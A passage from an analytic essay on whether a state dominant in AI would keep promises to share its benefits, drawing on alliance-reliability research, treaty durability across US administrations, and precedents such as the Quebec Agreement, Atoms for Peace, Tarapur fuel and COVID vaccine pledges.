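Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. China shelled the islands of Kinmen and Matsu and cut off their supplies. The United States sent Taiwan howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply boats and landed guns that could fire nuclear shells. The blockade failed and China declared a ceasefire. But a state counts as fighting in the data only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths, so the American response counts as a broken promise. The treaty required each side only to "act to meet the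 common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Almost all of America's bilateral defence treaties use this language, and it is hard to say what would violate it.

### Major powers break their word too

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, tried to explain why allies broke their promises in a quarter of cases between 1816 and 1944. Leaders give something up to form an alliance, so they usually mean to keep it. She therefore expected violations to come from states that lose little by reneging, or to follow changes that happened after the alliance formed.

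Leeds's evidence fits both expectations. Non-democracies violated their treaties more often than democracies did, which is the most direct support in the alliance record for trusting a democracy's word. But major powers also violated theirs more often than weaker states did. Leeds explains both findings by arguing that these states had less to lose by reneging. Changes in a state's power, or in how it made policy, also strongly predicted violation.

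These findings are mixed for a democracy on its way to dominance. Its elections and legislature count in its favour, but being a major power counts against it and lowers F in the inequality. Its power would also be changing by more than that of any state in her data, and a gain in power raises G. Its policymaking could change as well, if a president used the urgency of AI to take decisions away from Congress.

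A democracy could be more likely than an autocracy to keep its promises and still be unreliable. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary autocracy breaks one promise for every three it keeps. Suppose also that being a democracy halves the odds of breaking a promise and that dominance quadruples them.

| Chance of breaking the promise | Not dominant | Dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 25% | 57% |
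| Democracy | 14% | 40% |

With these numbers, other governments would be right to prefer a dominant democracy to a dominant autocracy, but to trust it less than an ordinary autocracy, because the shift in power matters more than the form of government. Nobody knows the real multipliers for a shift as large as the one AI might bring.

### Promises written to be kept

Democracies may also do well in Leeds's data because, as *Careful Commitments* argues, they choose promises they can probably keep. To test this, Chiba and colleagues examined 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. Of these, 32% obliged members only to consult each other in a crisis. Among the 260 that included a duty to defend, 45% limited it to particular attackers, places or circumstances.

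Alliances with a larger share of democracies among their founding members were more likely to require only consultation. Defence pacts with a larger share of democracies were also more likely to limit members' obligations. These results hold when NATO, American alliances or alliances formed during the Cold War are excluded. But the finding about limits is weaker when alliances with at least one democratic member are compared with alliances that have none, so a single democracy may not be able to impose its preferred wording on the others.

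Britain and France made a loose commitment of this kind in 1912. Their military staffs made plans to fight together, and the governments agreed to consult at once if war threatened, but the text made clear that either could stay out without breaking the agreement. Such a treaty deters an enemy less than a firm pledge does, but it left both governments less likely to have to break their word.

A state's choice of which promises to make can make it look more faithful than it is. Suppose an autocracy and a democracy each have 20 allies, and each ally is attacked once. Both states care about 10 of their allies and would join 9 of those wars. They care much less about the other 10 and would join only 3. The autocracy has promised to fight for all 20, while the democracy has promised to fight for the first 10 and to consult with the rest.

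| | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wars joined for close allies | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Wars joined for distant allies | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All wars joined | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Promises to fight that it kept | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

The two states behave identically in every war. Sabrosky's method would give both of them 60%. Leeds, Long and Mitchell's method excludes the consultation pacts and would give the democracy 90%. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how often an ally gets help and the second measures how often a state does what it promised.

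The democracy's distant allies still gain something, because they know in advance not to count on its help and can arm themselves or look for another protector. The same would be true of a promise to share AI. A careful democracy might agree to consult before it cuts off foreign access to its models, guarantee access "subject to national security", or renew the arrangement every five years. It could keep all of these promises and share very little. But a foreign government that asked for guaranteed supply and was offered only consultation would learn that the democracy expects to want a way out.

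A firm promise is more credible when the leader making it expects to be punished for breaking it. Other governments therefore have reason to use their bargaining power to get firm wording, and to treat a vague text as a partial refusal.

Domestic politics and the partner's concerns also influence the wording of treaties. Chiba and colleagues cite work by Mattes and by Moravcsik suggesting that some democratic leaders want firmer commitments because they fear that a rival party will abandon the policy after an election. Leppo argues in a doctoral dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, that states consider a prospective ally's reliability when they negotiate how precise a treaty will be and how closely its members will work together. A precise treaty may therefore reflect the partner's distrust of the democracy as much as the democracy's sincerity.

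### Quiet neighbourhoods

Nieman and Gibler found democracies neither more nor less reliable than other allies. In a 2023 post for the blog Political Violence At A Glance, they explain this mainly by regional conditions, not by voters or treaty drafting. Democracies cluster in regions such as Western Europe that settled their worst territorial disputes long ago, while autocracies are more common where such disputes continue. Allies in a dangerous region are more likely to need each other's help, and more likely to abandon each other when that help is needed.

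In their results, whether states honour their alliances depends on the strategic setting and the opportunity to renege. They cite France, a democracy that abandoned democratic Czechoslovakia in 1938.

If democracies only faced fewer tests, they would break fewer promises in total but would not keep a higher share of the promises that war tested, so this part of the argument doesn't answer Leeds. Nieman and Gibler's argument also requires that democracies face easier tests. That is plausible, since they find that the risk of violation is higher in more dangerous surroundings. Storm also cites work by Kuo showing that alliances never tested by war have a higher share of democratic members and more trade among their members.

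In a master's thesis, *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, Harrison (2013) also found little support in data from 1816 to 1991 for the usual claims about democratic allies. Harrison counted an alliance as broken only if one party invoked the treaty and the other failed to comply. Gartzke and Gleditsch, as described earlier, found democracies less reliable. Given three such results, the advantage that Leeds found looks fragile. It may be real before 1945, but it seems to depend on the period and on which other factors the researcher takes into account.

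A state's power is a safer predictor of whether it will honour an alliance than its regime type. Leeds found that power mattered alongside regime type, and Nieman and Gibler's emphasis on opportunities to renege also suggests that power matters, since few states would ever have a better opportunity than one that dominated in AI. Their other finding, that allies in dangerous regions stay out of wars because fighting is risky, is less relevant. A dominant state could send money or run a model for foreigners without endangering itself, but it would be tempted to renege by what it could gain from stopping.

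Nieman and Gibler advise NATO's newer members to ask for troops, training and weapons instead of relying on the treaty. A government negotiating over AI could similarly ask for chips and data centres on its own territory before it accepts another state's lead.

### From joining a war to sharing for decades

A record of joining wars is weak evidence about whether a state will keep a promise to share wealth or access. One reason is that a sharing promise is tested in every budget, whereas an alliance may be tested once in a generation, when the ally decides within days or weeks whether to fight. Before 1945, states kept their alliances about 75% of the time. For a sharing promise to have a 75% chance of lasting 30 years, it would need about a 99% chance of surviving each year. If the yearly chance were 95%, the chance of lasting 30 years would be only 21%.

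Honouring an alliance often also serves a state's own interests. An ally's defeat may leave the attacker stronger and closer. Chiba and colleagues note that a state can lose other things by abandoning an ally, including trade, diplomatic support and the ally's help in a later war. They also cite studies by Gibler and by Crescenzi and colleagues, which found that states with a record of violations had more trouble forming new alliances. A good record built under these penalties gives little idea of how a state would behave once it no longer needed allies.

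Non-aggression pacts are the closest match in the alliance data to a promise of restraint. Chiba and colleagues exclude treaties that promise only non-aggression, because they see them as closer to agreements for managing conflict than to alliances. The evidence that democracies draft carefully therefore doesn't cover the promise a weaker rival would most want from a dominant state. In 1956 the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising despite its non-aggression and defence commitments to Hungary, which had no way to punish it. The Soviet Union was an autocracy, but a similar imbalance of power would exist between a state that dominated AI and its weaker rivals.

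American forces in Europe may be a better precedent for sharing AI over decades than any single war. The United States kept troops there under presidents of both parties, at its own expense and mostly in peacetime. Storm puts the number at up to 193,000 soldiers after 1945 and about 60,000 by the end of the century. A democracy can evidently sustain an expensive commitment to foreigners for 50 years, at least while it has a rival to contain. But the United States also cut its force by more than two thirds without violating the North Atlantic Treaty, which did not specify how many soldiers it had to send. A promise of "access to advanced AI" that specified no model, quantity or date would leave a democracy just as free to reduce what it shared.

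## Do agreements survive a change of government?

A promise to share AI dominance for decades would outlast the government that made it, so other states have to judge whether later governments would keep it. Elections regularly bring in people who opposed their predecessors' policies, but the main statistical evidence suggests that democracies stay in their alliances through such changes more reliably than other states do.

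Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 and recorded when a state ended one before its scheduled end date. Non-democracies were more likely to do so after a new leader came to power with different domestic supporters, but in democracies such a change had no effect.

This research counts a new leader as a change only if that leader depends on different groups in society from those that kept the previous leader in power, according to QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, a data page from the University of Gothenburg. A new president would normally count if he succeeds one from the other party, but not if he succeeds one from his own. The outcome is also narrower than the one in the previous section because it covers only formal endings. A government that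 stays in an alliance but does little for its ally therefore still looks reliable.

### Why new governments often keep old policies

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the research to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. They covered countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as steady as non-democracies on alliances, UN votes and sanctions, and often steadier. On trade, however, democracies were also more likely to change course when a leader with different supporters took over.

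A promise to share AI's benefits is more like trade policy than a UN vote. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) explains that trade matters a lot to voters and has clear winners and losers, whereas few voters follow the General Assembly. Payments to foreigners would also have visible losers at home, so the exception for trade may be a better guide to a sharing promise than the general finding of consistency.

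Mattes gives two reasons why policy is steady in democracies. Legislatures, courts and civil servants can block or slow changes. A new leader may also not want much change, because winning an election takes so many votes that successive leaders share some of their supporters. If two leaders each win 55% of the same electorate, at least 10% of voters must have supported both. In an oligarchy where a leader needs the support of only 5% of the population, two successive leaders may have no supporters in common.

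But *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) reports that democracies also go through these changes more often. Suppose that over 20 years an autocracy has one such change, with a 40% risk of ending an agreement, and a democracy has three. The agreement has a 60% chance of surviving in the autocracy. In the democracy, it has a 73% chance if each change carries a 10% risk, and a 51% chance if each carries a 20% risk. The agreement is more likely to survive in the democracy only if the risk at each change is below about 16%.

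### Binding the next government

A government that expects to lose power can try to limit what its successors may do. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes, 2012) compared defence pacts with consultation pacts, which leave future leaders more freedom. In data from 1945 to 2003, governments were more likely to choose a defence pact if their potential successors had different views of the alliance and if they expected to lose power soon. They were less likely to do so when binding their successors would have serious drawbacks.

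Firm wording is hard to interpret. It makes an agreement harder to leave, but a government may have chosen it because the opposition dislikes the deal. If a president in his last year signed a detailed promise to share AI, other states would need to find out whether the next president's party had agreed to it.

The cost condition is also a problem. A defence pact costs little in years when nobody attacks, while a sharing promise would take money from the government that signed it as well as from its successors. A government could avoid most of that cost by scheduling payments to start after it leaves office, but then the promise would be very weak evidence that it was willing to pay.

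### Has polarisation changed the picture?

Most of the evidence that democracies are steady in their commitments comes from decades when the American parties were less hostile to each other. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Schultz argues in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that partisan hostility weakens American commitments. Presidents struggle to win bipartisan support for treaties, and policy swings sharply when the other party takes office, so allies and adversaries have less reason to rely on either party's promises.

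In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her 2025 book on the subject, Myrick (2026) describes how polarization makes agreements less likely to survive a change of government. Voters come to care more about getting the policy they want than about how the country enters or leaves an agreement. Congress becomes less able to check presidents, who make and break commitments for short-term advantage. Presidents also avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties by choosing forms of agreement that are easier for the next president to abandon.

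In 2012 the Senate rejected a disability treaty modelled on American law. Senators voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the required two thirds. Bob Dole, a former Republican Senate leader who was wounded in the Second World War, came in his wheelchair to ask for support. Nearly all Republicans voted no, according to a former American diplomat in The Atlantic's *Polarized Politics Has Infected American Diplomacy* (2020). The treaty would have cost the United States very little, so a treaty that sent money abroad would presumably be even harder to ratify.

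Myrick also tested whether voters judge foreign policy by party. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a crisis under either President Harris or President Trump. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. Evers and colleagues found in 2016 that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for an empty threat, but they measured the penalty for backing down, not overall approval, so both results can be true. If a president's supporters approve of nearly everything he does, though, even a real penalty for inconsistency may lose him few votes.

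Polarisation also reduces the overlap between successive leaders' supporters. Mattes worries that if voters move to the extremes, nobody will be left in the middle to pull leaders towards moderate policies. She is most concerned that new governments will undo what the other side did simply because the other side did it.

There is a reasonable case against reading too much into this. Friedman (2024) argues in *International Security* that recent disputes concern an expanded foreign policy agenda, and that neither party has abandoned the older commitments both used to support. He adds that the Truman and Eisenhower administrations already recognised that bipartisanship could not sustain the kinds of commitments that now divide the parties. Leeds suggests in Rice University's *New Rice book* that Brexit and some of Trump's changes may prove to be exceptions.

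Friedman's argument is encouraging about NATO but less so about AI, because a promise to share AI's benefits would be a new and ambitious commitment. Myrick lists national defence among the subjects on which Congress remains fairly united, along with economic and technological competition with other great powers. This suggests that American efforts to win the AI race would survive an election, but not that a promise to share the benefits would.

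### Agreements that the United States left

The Iran nuclear deal is the clearest modern example of an American reversal after an election. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. Iran, an autocracy, kept its side of the deal for about a year longer than the United States did.

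Iran had good reason to expect this. During the talks, an Iranian diplomat asked the former diplomat who wrote in The Atlantic why he should believe that another administration wouldn't abandon the agreement. The American replied that the system would uphold it if everyone complied, and later admitted he was wrong. In March 2015, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans had sent Iran's leaders an open letter saying that a future president could easily reverse the deal.

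In Schultz's model of crises, foreigners can infer from an opposition party's objection that a threat may be a bluff. Cotton's objection was similarly informative about a promise. In his letter, he warned Iran that the next president could revoke the nuclear deal, which is what happened. Iran took the deal anyway and received more than two years of sanctions relief. A promise that may last only until the next election can still be worth accepting if the benefits arrive quickly and the recipient can restart what it gave up.

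Each change of president since 2016 has reversed American policy on the Paris climate agreement. Obama joined in 2016. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave, although the agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including 31 United Nations bodies. For the UN bodies, this meant ending American participation or funding as far as the law allowed. Not all the exits could take effect at once. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, requires a year's notice, so the United States could not leave it before January 2027.

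Leaving the climate convention would be harder to undo than leaving the Paris agreement. Only members of the convention can join the Paris agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's approval from 1992 would still be enough. One president can therefore end a commitment that a successor may need the votes of 67 senators to restore.

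### Agreements that lasted

Other agreements have survived changes of government. The United States has remained in NATO since 1949, through 11 changes of party in the White House. Trump often attacked the alliance in his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it, which Mattes thinks is part of the reason Trump didn't leave. Congress also stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. The Atlantic article warned in June 2020 that he might abandon New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, but the treaty remained in force until it expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

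The Panama Canal treaties are a closer parallel to a promise to share AI dominance, because the United States agreed to hand a valuable asset to a much weaker country. President Carter signed them in 1977, and the Senate approved them by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than they needed. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal, but he kept the treaties as president. In December 1989 American troops invaded Panama and overthrew its government, yet the United States still transferred the canal on schedule ten years later.

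The transfer of the Panama Canal is evidence that a democracy can keep an expensive and unpopular promise to a country that could not force it to. But the United States had limited reason to break the promise. By 1999 the largest warships and tankers no longer fit through the canal, and a second treaty let the United States keep defending the canal's neutrality. Trump reopened the matter in his January 2025 inaugural address, when he said the United States would take the canal back.

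An earlier deal with Iran also survived a change of party. On 19 January 1981, the day before Carter left office, his government agreed to release frozen Iranian assets in return for 52 American hostages. Iran freed them just after Reagan took the oath. He could have refused to carry out the rest, but his administration reviewed the agreement and decided to honour it. About $8 billion had already gone into an escrow account in London, so Reagan had less to withhold.

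Other democracies have mixed records too. Giorgia Meloni became Italy's prime minister in 2022 amid predictions that she would move the country away from the European Union and Ukraine. Mattes observed a year later that her policies were very similar to her predecessor's. Meloni kept the treaties that tied Italy to its main allies, but in December 2023 Italy left China's Belt and Road investment scheme, which an earlier government had joined in 2019 through a non-binding memorandum.

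Spain pulled its troops out of Iraq within weeks of a change of government in 2004. But *Paths towards coalition defection*, a study of the democracies that fought there, attributes early withdrawal to a change of leader only when the new leader was on the left and no election was near. Many of the leaders who withdrew troops had sent them in the first place. So a promise can fail without an election if the government that made it finds it too burdensome to keep.

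### What each kind of American agreement binds

American presidents can make four main kinds of commitment to other states. They differ in who must approve them and how easily a later government can end them.

| Form | Who approves it | What it binds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | The United States under international law; it is also federal law, but often needs a further statute to take effect at home | Presidents have given notice alone, though their right to do so is disputed |
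| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in both houses | The United States under international law, with a statute behind it at home | The president may claim a right to leave, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The United States under international law; at home it depends on the president's existing powers | A later president gives notice |
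| Political commitment | The president or his officials | Nobody legally | A later president stops complying |

The United States makes international agreements in several legal forms. The NATO and Panama Canal agreements are treaties approved by the Senate. The North American Free Trade Agreement was a congressional-executive agreement, which President George H. W. Bush signed and Clinton got through Congress in 1993. Trump later renegotiated it instead of leaving. The 1981 hostage agreement with Iran was a sole executive agreement, and Obama joined the Paris agreement without a vote in Congress. The Iran nuclear deal was only a political commitment, so Trump broke no treaty under American law when he left it.

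In these cases, agreements with stronger legal forms usually lasted longer, but the legal form does not explain all of the difference. A president who can win 67 votes in the Senate already has support from both parties, and that support might have protected a weaker agreement too. Obama used a political commitment with Iran partly because he could not have got a treaty through the Senate. A government negotiating over AI should therefore treat a president's choice to avoid Congress as evidence of opposition there.

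Presidents increasingly use agreements that don't need a two-thirds Senate vote, because a divided Senate often can't provide one, according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). For a promise to share AI dominance, a congressional-executive agreement may be the most realistic strong form. It needs fewer senators than a treaty, and it involves the House of Representatives, which must also vote to fund the payments. It also fits Martin's argument that legislators who have approved a commitment are more likely to carry it out.

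None of these forms prevents Congress from changing its mind. If Congress passes a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute. The United States would still be violating international law, but only other states could penalize it, and a dominant state would have little to fear from them.

### Who may withdraw

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. The question reached the Supreme Court after Carter gave notice that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, under which the United States had helped break China's blockade in 1958. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed their consent.

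In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought it was a political question that courts should not answer. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a whole had not yet confronted the president. The defense treaty with Taiwan ended on 1 January 1980. Later presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

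In its annual defence law of December 2023, Congress barred the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO, or spending money to do so, unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a new law. If a president defied this, Congress and the president would be in the conflict that Powell found missing in 1979, but no court has yet decided whether such a law is constitutional.

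The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over member countries, is a discouraging precedent. In 2019 Congress required the government to tell it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The United States left that November.

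A South African court was firmer, ruling in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without Parliament's consent. South Africa is still a member. Where a democracy's courts are willing to rule like this, its treaties are harder to abandon than American ones. But such a ruling only keeps a country in an agreement, and its government can still deliver less than its partners expected.

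Notice periods give partners some protection even when nobody can stop a withdrawal. The NATO treaty and the Paris Agreement both require a year's notice. That might be long enough for a country to find another supplier of AI models, if one exists, but not to build its own chip factories.

### Paying beyond one Congress

A promise of payment faces a further obstacle, because no Congress can permanently bind the next. A new Congress can repeal earlier laws and cancel unspent funds. The government also needs Congress's approval to spend anything, and much of that approval comes one year at a time. American University's *How Does Polarization Impact US Foreign Policy?* (2024) explains that a president can't provide aid to other countries unless Congress appropriates the funds.

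The United States cancelled most of its pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries deal with climate change, after a change of government. Obama pledged $3 billion in 2014, and Biden pledged another $3 billion in 2023. The fund had received $2 billion of this when the Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion in early 2025.

Long-term payments to foreigners can work, though. Since 1986 the United States has paid the Marshall Islands and Micronesia under agreements that let it keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory. Palau has had a similar agreement since 1994. These agreements resemble the AI bargain on a small scale, since small states accept American military dominance in return for money and services. They have survived several changes of the party in power, and in 2024 Congress renewed them with about $7 billion over 20 years.

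Congress approved that money for the whole period, which makes a practical difference. If payments need a vote every year, opponents can stop them by doing nothing. Once Congress has approved 20 years of payments, opponents have to pass a new law to cancel them. Palau learned how much this matters when it agreed on new terms with the United States in 2010 and Congress did not fully fund them until 2018. (Whether a president can refuse to spend money that Congress has approved is a question for a later section.)

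The Pacific agreements are small, however. The United States pays about $350 million a year and in return gets military control over a huge area of ocean. A promise to share AI dominance might cost hundreds of times more, and by the time the payments fell due, the dominant state might no longer need what it had bought.

### How long a promise would last

Small risks add up over elections as they do over years. If each presidential election carries a 20% chance of reversal, the promise has an 80% chance of surviving one election, a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving two, about 51% of surviving three and about 41% of surviving four.

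| Chance of reversal at each election | Survives one election | Survives four | Survives eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 40% | 60% | 13% | 2% |

The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has a representative sample of promises like this one. To have a 75% chance of surviving four elections, a promise would need a risk of no more than about 7% at each. Leeds and colleagues' results for alliances make a risk that low plausible for a treaty that both parties support. For a political commitment that one party has campaigned against, as Republicans did against the Iran deal, the risk may be even higher than 40%.

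Some promises are also sturdier than others, so a long record is valuable. Suppose half of all promises are sturdy, with a 5% risk of being broken at each election, and the other half are fragile, with a 35% risk. The average risk at the first election is still 20%, but about 50% of the promises survive four elections, compared with 41% if every promise faced a 20% risk. Of those survivors, 82% are sturdy, so a survivor has about a 90% chance of lasting through the next election. This helps to explain why people trust NATO more than a new agreement, but it assumes that the risk to each promise stays the same. If the leading state came to dominate after the fourth election, its record would be a poor guide to the fifth.

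Paying more up front can reduce the damage from a reversal. If a government promised five equal payments, one now and one after each of the next four elections, and each election carried a 20% risk of reversal, recipients would get about 67% of the total on average. If it paid 40% now and 15% after each election, they would get about 75%.

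## What democracies did with decisive technology they had promised to share

Governments rarely promise to share the technology behind their lead. The United States made such a promise in 1944, about a year before it became the only country with atomic bombs. Since then, it and other democracies have promised other countries aid, reactor fuel and vaccines, with mixed results. In June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two leading AI models, although it had never promised them access.

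### The atomic bomb and Britain

Britain began the first project to design an atomic bomb in 1941 and pressed the United States to take the idea seriously. By 1943 the American project was far larger, and the Americans had largely stopped sharing their results. On 19 August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement to pool the two countries' work. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to use it against anyone else only if both agreed. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial use it could make of nuclear energy after the war.

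Britain then sent many of its best nuclear scientists to North America and gave up on building its own wartime bomb. A rival that accepted the AI bargain would have to do much the same.

The Quebec Agreement left open whether the Americans would go on sharing weapons research after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short note, or aide-mémoire, on the question in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They agreed in it that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

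Both documents were secret executive agreements. Roosevelt told so few people about the Hyde Park note that American officials couldn't find their copy after he died in April 1945. It turned up years later among the papers of his naval aide, apparently because a clerk thought the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", had something to do with ships.

The United States kept part of its word by obtaining British consent in July 1945 before using the bomb against Japan. But President Harry Truman read the promise of collaboration narrowly. In November 1945 he signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. In April 1946 he told Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, that the statement did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a nuclear plant.

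Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act put American nuclear work under civilian control and banned giving any foreign country the information Britain wanted. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 265 votes to 79. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that Congress would not have passed the act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement.

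That is hard to fully believe, because Congress learned of the agreement in 1947 and did not repair the damage. The senators who heard about it were angry that Britain had a say over American use of the bomb, and some wanted to withhold economic aid until Britain gave up that right. Britain gave it up in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of technical information. Secrecy had kept q in the inequality near zero, since nobody could punish a breach of a promise they had never heard of, and A was low too once the promise was known.

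Britain went ahead alone, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Britain and the United States signed a new agreement the next day, and it is still in force.

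The restored cooperation has lasted almost 70 years, which counts in favour of promises that Congress has approved. But the Americans resumed sharing only once Britain could build the weapons on its own, so they had much less to gain by holding back. A state that shut down its own AI programme in return for a sharing promise would give up the kind of independent capability that helped Britain regain access.

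### The Marshall Plan

While Congress was withholding nuclear secrets from Britain, it was also preparing to give Britain a great deal of money. Secretary of State George Marshall proposed American aid for European recovery in a speech in June 1947, and the administration later asked for $17 billion over four years. The Senate passed the bill by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74, and it became law in April 1948. Republicans controlled both houses and hoped to defeat Truman that November.

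The whole process was public, and each recipient also signed an agreement with the United States. Congress refused to commit the full sum in advance and voted the money year by year. Even so, Europe received about $13 billion by the end of 1951, roughly three quarters of what the administration had asked for. The aid cost the United States around 1% of its output a year.

Congress could have stopped the aid at any of its annual votes. It didn't, partly because many Americans gained from the aid. European governments spent much of the money on American food, fuel and machinery, and the law reserved half of the cargo for American ships. Farmers, manufacturers and shipowners therefore had a stake in the next payment, as English lenders had in the Crown's debts. Fear of communism also helped keep the aid going, especially after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

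The Marshall Plan was part of the postwar settlement on which Ikenberry based his theory of strategic restraint. It is the best evidence that a very powerful democracy will pay for other countries' prosperity, but it is weaker evidence that one will keep a promise it is tempted to break. The United States had little to gain from reneging because it wanted a strong Western Europe to counter the Soviet Union. A state whose dominance in AI left it without rivals would not have that reason to pay.

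### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The plan, known as Atoms for Peace, centred on a new international agency. The nuclear powers would give the agency uranium from their stockpiles, which it would store and distribute for power, medicine and farming.

Eisenhower could not override the McMahon Act with a speech, so he needed Congress to change it. In 1954 Congress rewrote the law to allow civilian cooperation under agreements with individual countries. The administration had to submit these agreements to a congressional committee before they took effect. The United States later exported more than 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, mostly as fuel for research reactors. It also paid up to $350,000 towards the cost of a reactor.

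The international uranium bank never became important. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the United States and its customers preferred to deal with each other directly. So the United States delivered generously on the part of the plan that let it choose recipients and attach conditions, but much less on the part that would have put uranium under someone else's control.

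Atoms for Peace also served American interests by finding customers for American reactor builders and competing with similar Soviet offers. Above all, the United States kept its weapons designs to itself. A leader in AI could similarly give away medical and educational systems while keeping its best models for research and war. Other countries would benefit, but they would be no safer from the leader's power.

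### Reactor fuel for India

The Tarapur power station near Bombay, now Mumbai, was one product of this policy. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the station's enriched uranium for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other fuel there. The agreement was public and Congress could review it, but it was not a treaty and the Senate did not vote on it. An American company built the two reactors with an American loan, and they began producing power in 1969.

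In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from another reactor. Canada had supplied that reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful use. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which let countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states buy American reactor fuel only if they opened all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. India had accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused them elsewhere, and it argued that a new American law could not change the terms of an existing agreement.

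American institutions then disagreed about whether to supply the fuel. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports, unanimously refused two applications to ship fuel to Tarapur. President Carter overruled it. Both houses of Congress had to object to stop him. The House objected by a wide margin, but the Senate backed Carter 48 to 46. That was the last such exception. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

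The United States stopped supplying Tarapur a little over halfway through the 30 years it had promised. This counts against the view that publicity and legislators make a promise safe, because Congress knew about this promise and overrode it, while a president tried to keep it. India's nuclear test did give the United States a serious reason to reconsider, even though India had not diverted fuel from Tarapur.

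The cut-off did limited harm because France could make the same fuel. India had promised to use only American uranium, but the United States agreed to let it switch. If one state's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, a country that had built its hospitals and power grid around that AI would have no comparable supplier to switch to.

### Vaccines that came late

COVID-19 vaccines, though not a decisive weapon, were scarce for most of 2021, and rich democracies had bought far more than their share. At their June 2021 summit, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, made a public political commitment to give at least 870 million doses to other countries over the following year. Later pledges brought the American commitment alone to 1.1 billion doses.

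By October 2021 rich countries had promised about 1.8 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine and delivered 14% of them, according to a count by campaign groups. The United States had delivered about 177 million of its 1.1 billion, and Britain fewer than 10 million of its 100 million. Most of the deadlines had not yet passed, but an extra dose did the most good during this period, and several rich countries were about to offer their own citizens a third.

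Deliveries rose once the shortage eased. The United States eventually gave away a little under 700 million doses, roughly 60% of its pledge. By then, the shortfall was partly due to falling demand. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because the doses would soon expire.

Governments made most of these decisions without their legislatures. The European Union began requiring permission for vaccine exports in January 2021, and in March Italy used the rule to stop 250,000 doses bound for Australia. India, a poorer democracy, suspended most exports that spring as its own cases soared, and the international vaccine scheme COVAX lost its main supplier. Congress did play a part in the United States, where it funded the purchase of doses but in 2022 did not approve $5 billion that the Biden administration wanted for the global response,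 including help with getting vaccines to people.

For a promise to share AI, the delay may be more worrying than the final shortfall. A count of doses makes the American record look fairly good, but a dose that arrives after the worst wave is worth much less than one that arrives before it. Access to AI models could lose value in the same way if a dominant state supplied each one a year late. (A later section covers China's vaccine pledges.)

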